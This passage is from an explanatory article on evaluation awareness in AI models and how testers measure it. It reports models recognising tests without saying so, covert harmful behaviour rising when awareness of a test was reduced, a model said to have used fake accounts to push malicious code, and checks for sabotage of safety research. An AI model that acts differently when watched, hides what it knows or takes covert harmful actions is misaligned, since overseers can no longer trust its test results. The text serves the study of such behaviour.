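More realistic tests can make $s_T$ closer to $s_U$. None of the models in Souly's study could reliably tell the simulated research company from real deployment data, but testers have to check this again for each new model, since a better model may notice details that earlier ones missed. Realism can also be dangerous. Internet access made the security exercise more lifelike but also let the model reach real people, and UK AISI no longer gives internet access by default in such tests.

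Replayed conversations look real to a model because they are real conversations. In OpenAI's study, models classified replayed conversations as tests about as often as production conversations. Traditional tests did not match production in this way. But ordinary conversations rarely give a model the chance to do something very harmful, so replay is better for estimating the rate of common failures, and constructed scenarios such as Siren's are still needed for rare and serious ones.

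Researchers can also measure $b_0 - b_1$ directly by changing a model's awareness that it is being tested and observing its behavior. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behavior increased when this awareness was reduced and decreased when it was added. Ordinary tests would therefore have made the models in those experiments look safer than they were. The intervention may affect a model in other ways, so the measured difference isn't necessarily the one that naturally occurring awareness would produce.

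A model can recognize a test without mentioning it, so counting mentions isn't enough. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites results for Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified tests 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Anthropic therefore also examines models' internal activity. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that this activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. According to cheema, Anthropic published little or no estimate of whether awareness made those choices better or worse, or by how much.

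That estimate would help settle whether newer Claude models behave better in tests because of improved training or because they know they are being evaluated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree on this. UK AISI found no spontaneous sabotage of safety research by two earlier models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, but couldn't rule out that they behaved differently because they recognized the test. The same uncertainty applies to the drop in Siren from 25.8% for Mythos 5 to at most 1.6% for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had added training against such behavior, which may well explain most of the improvement, but the newer model was also more suspicious of tests.
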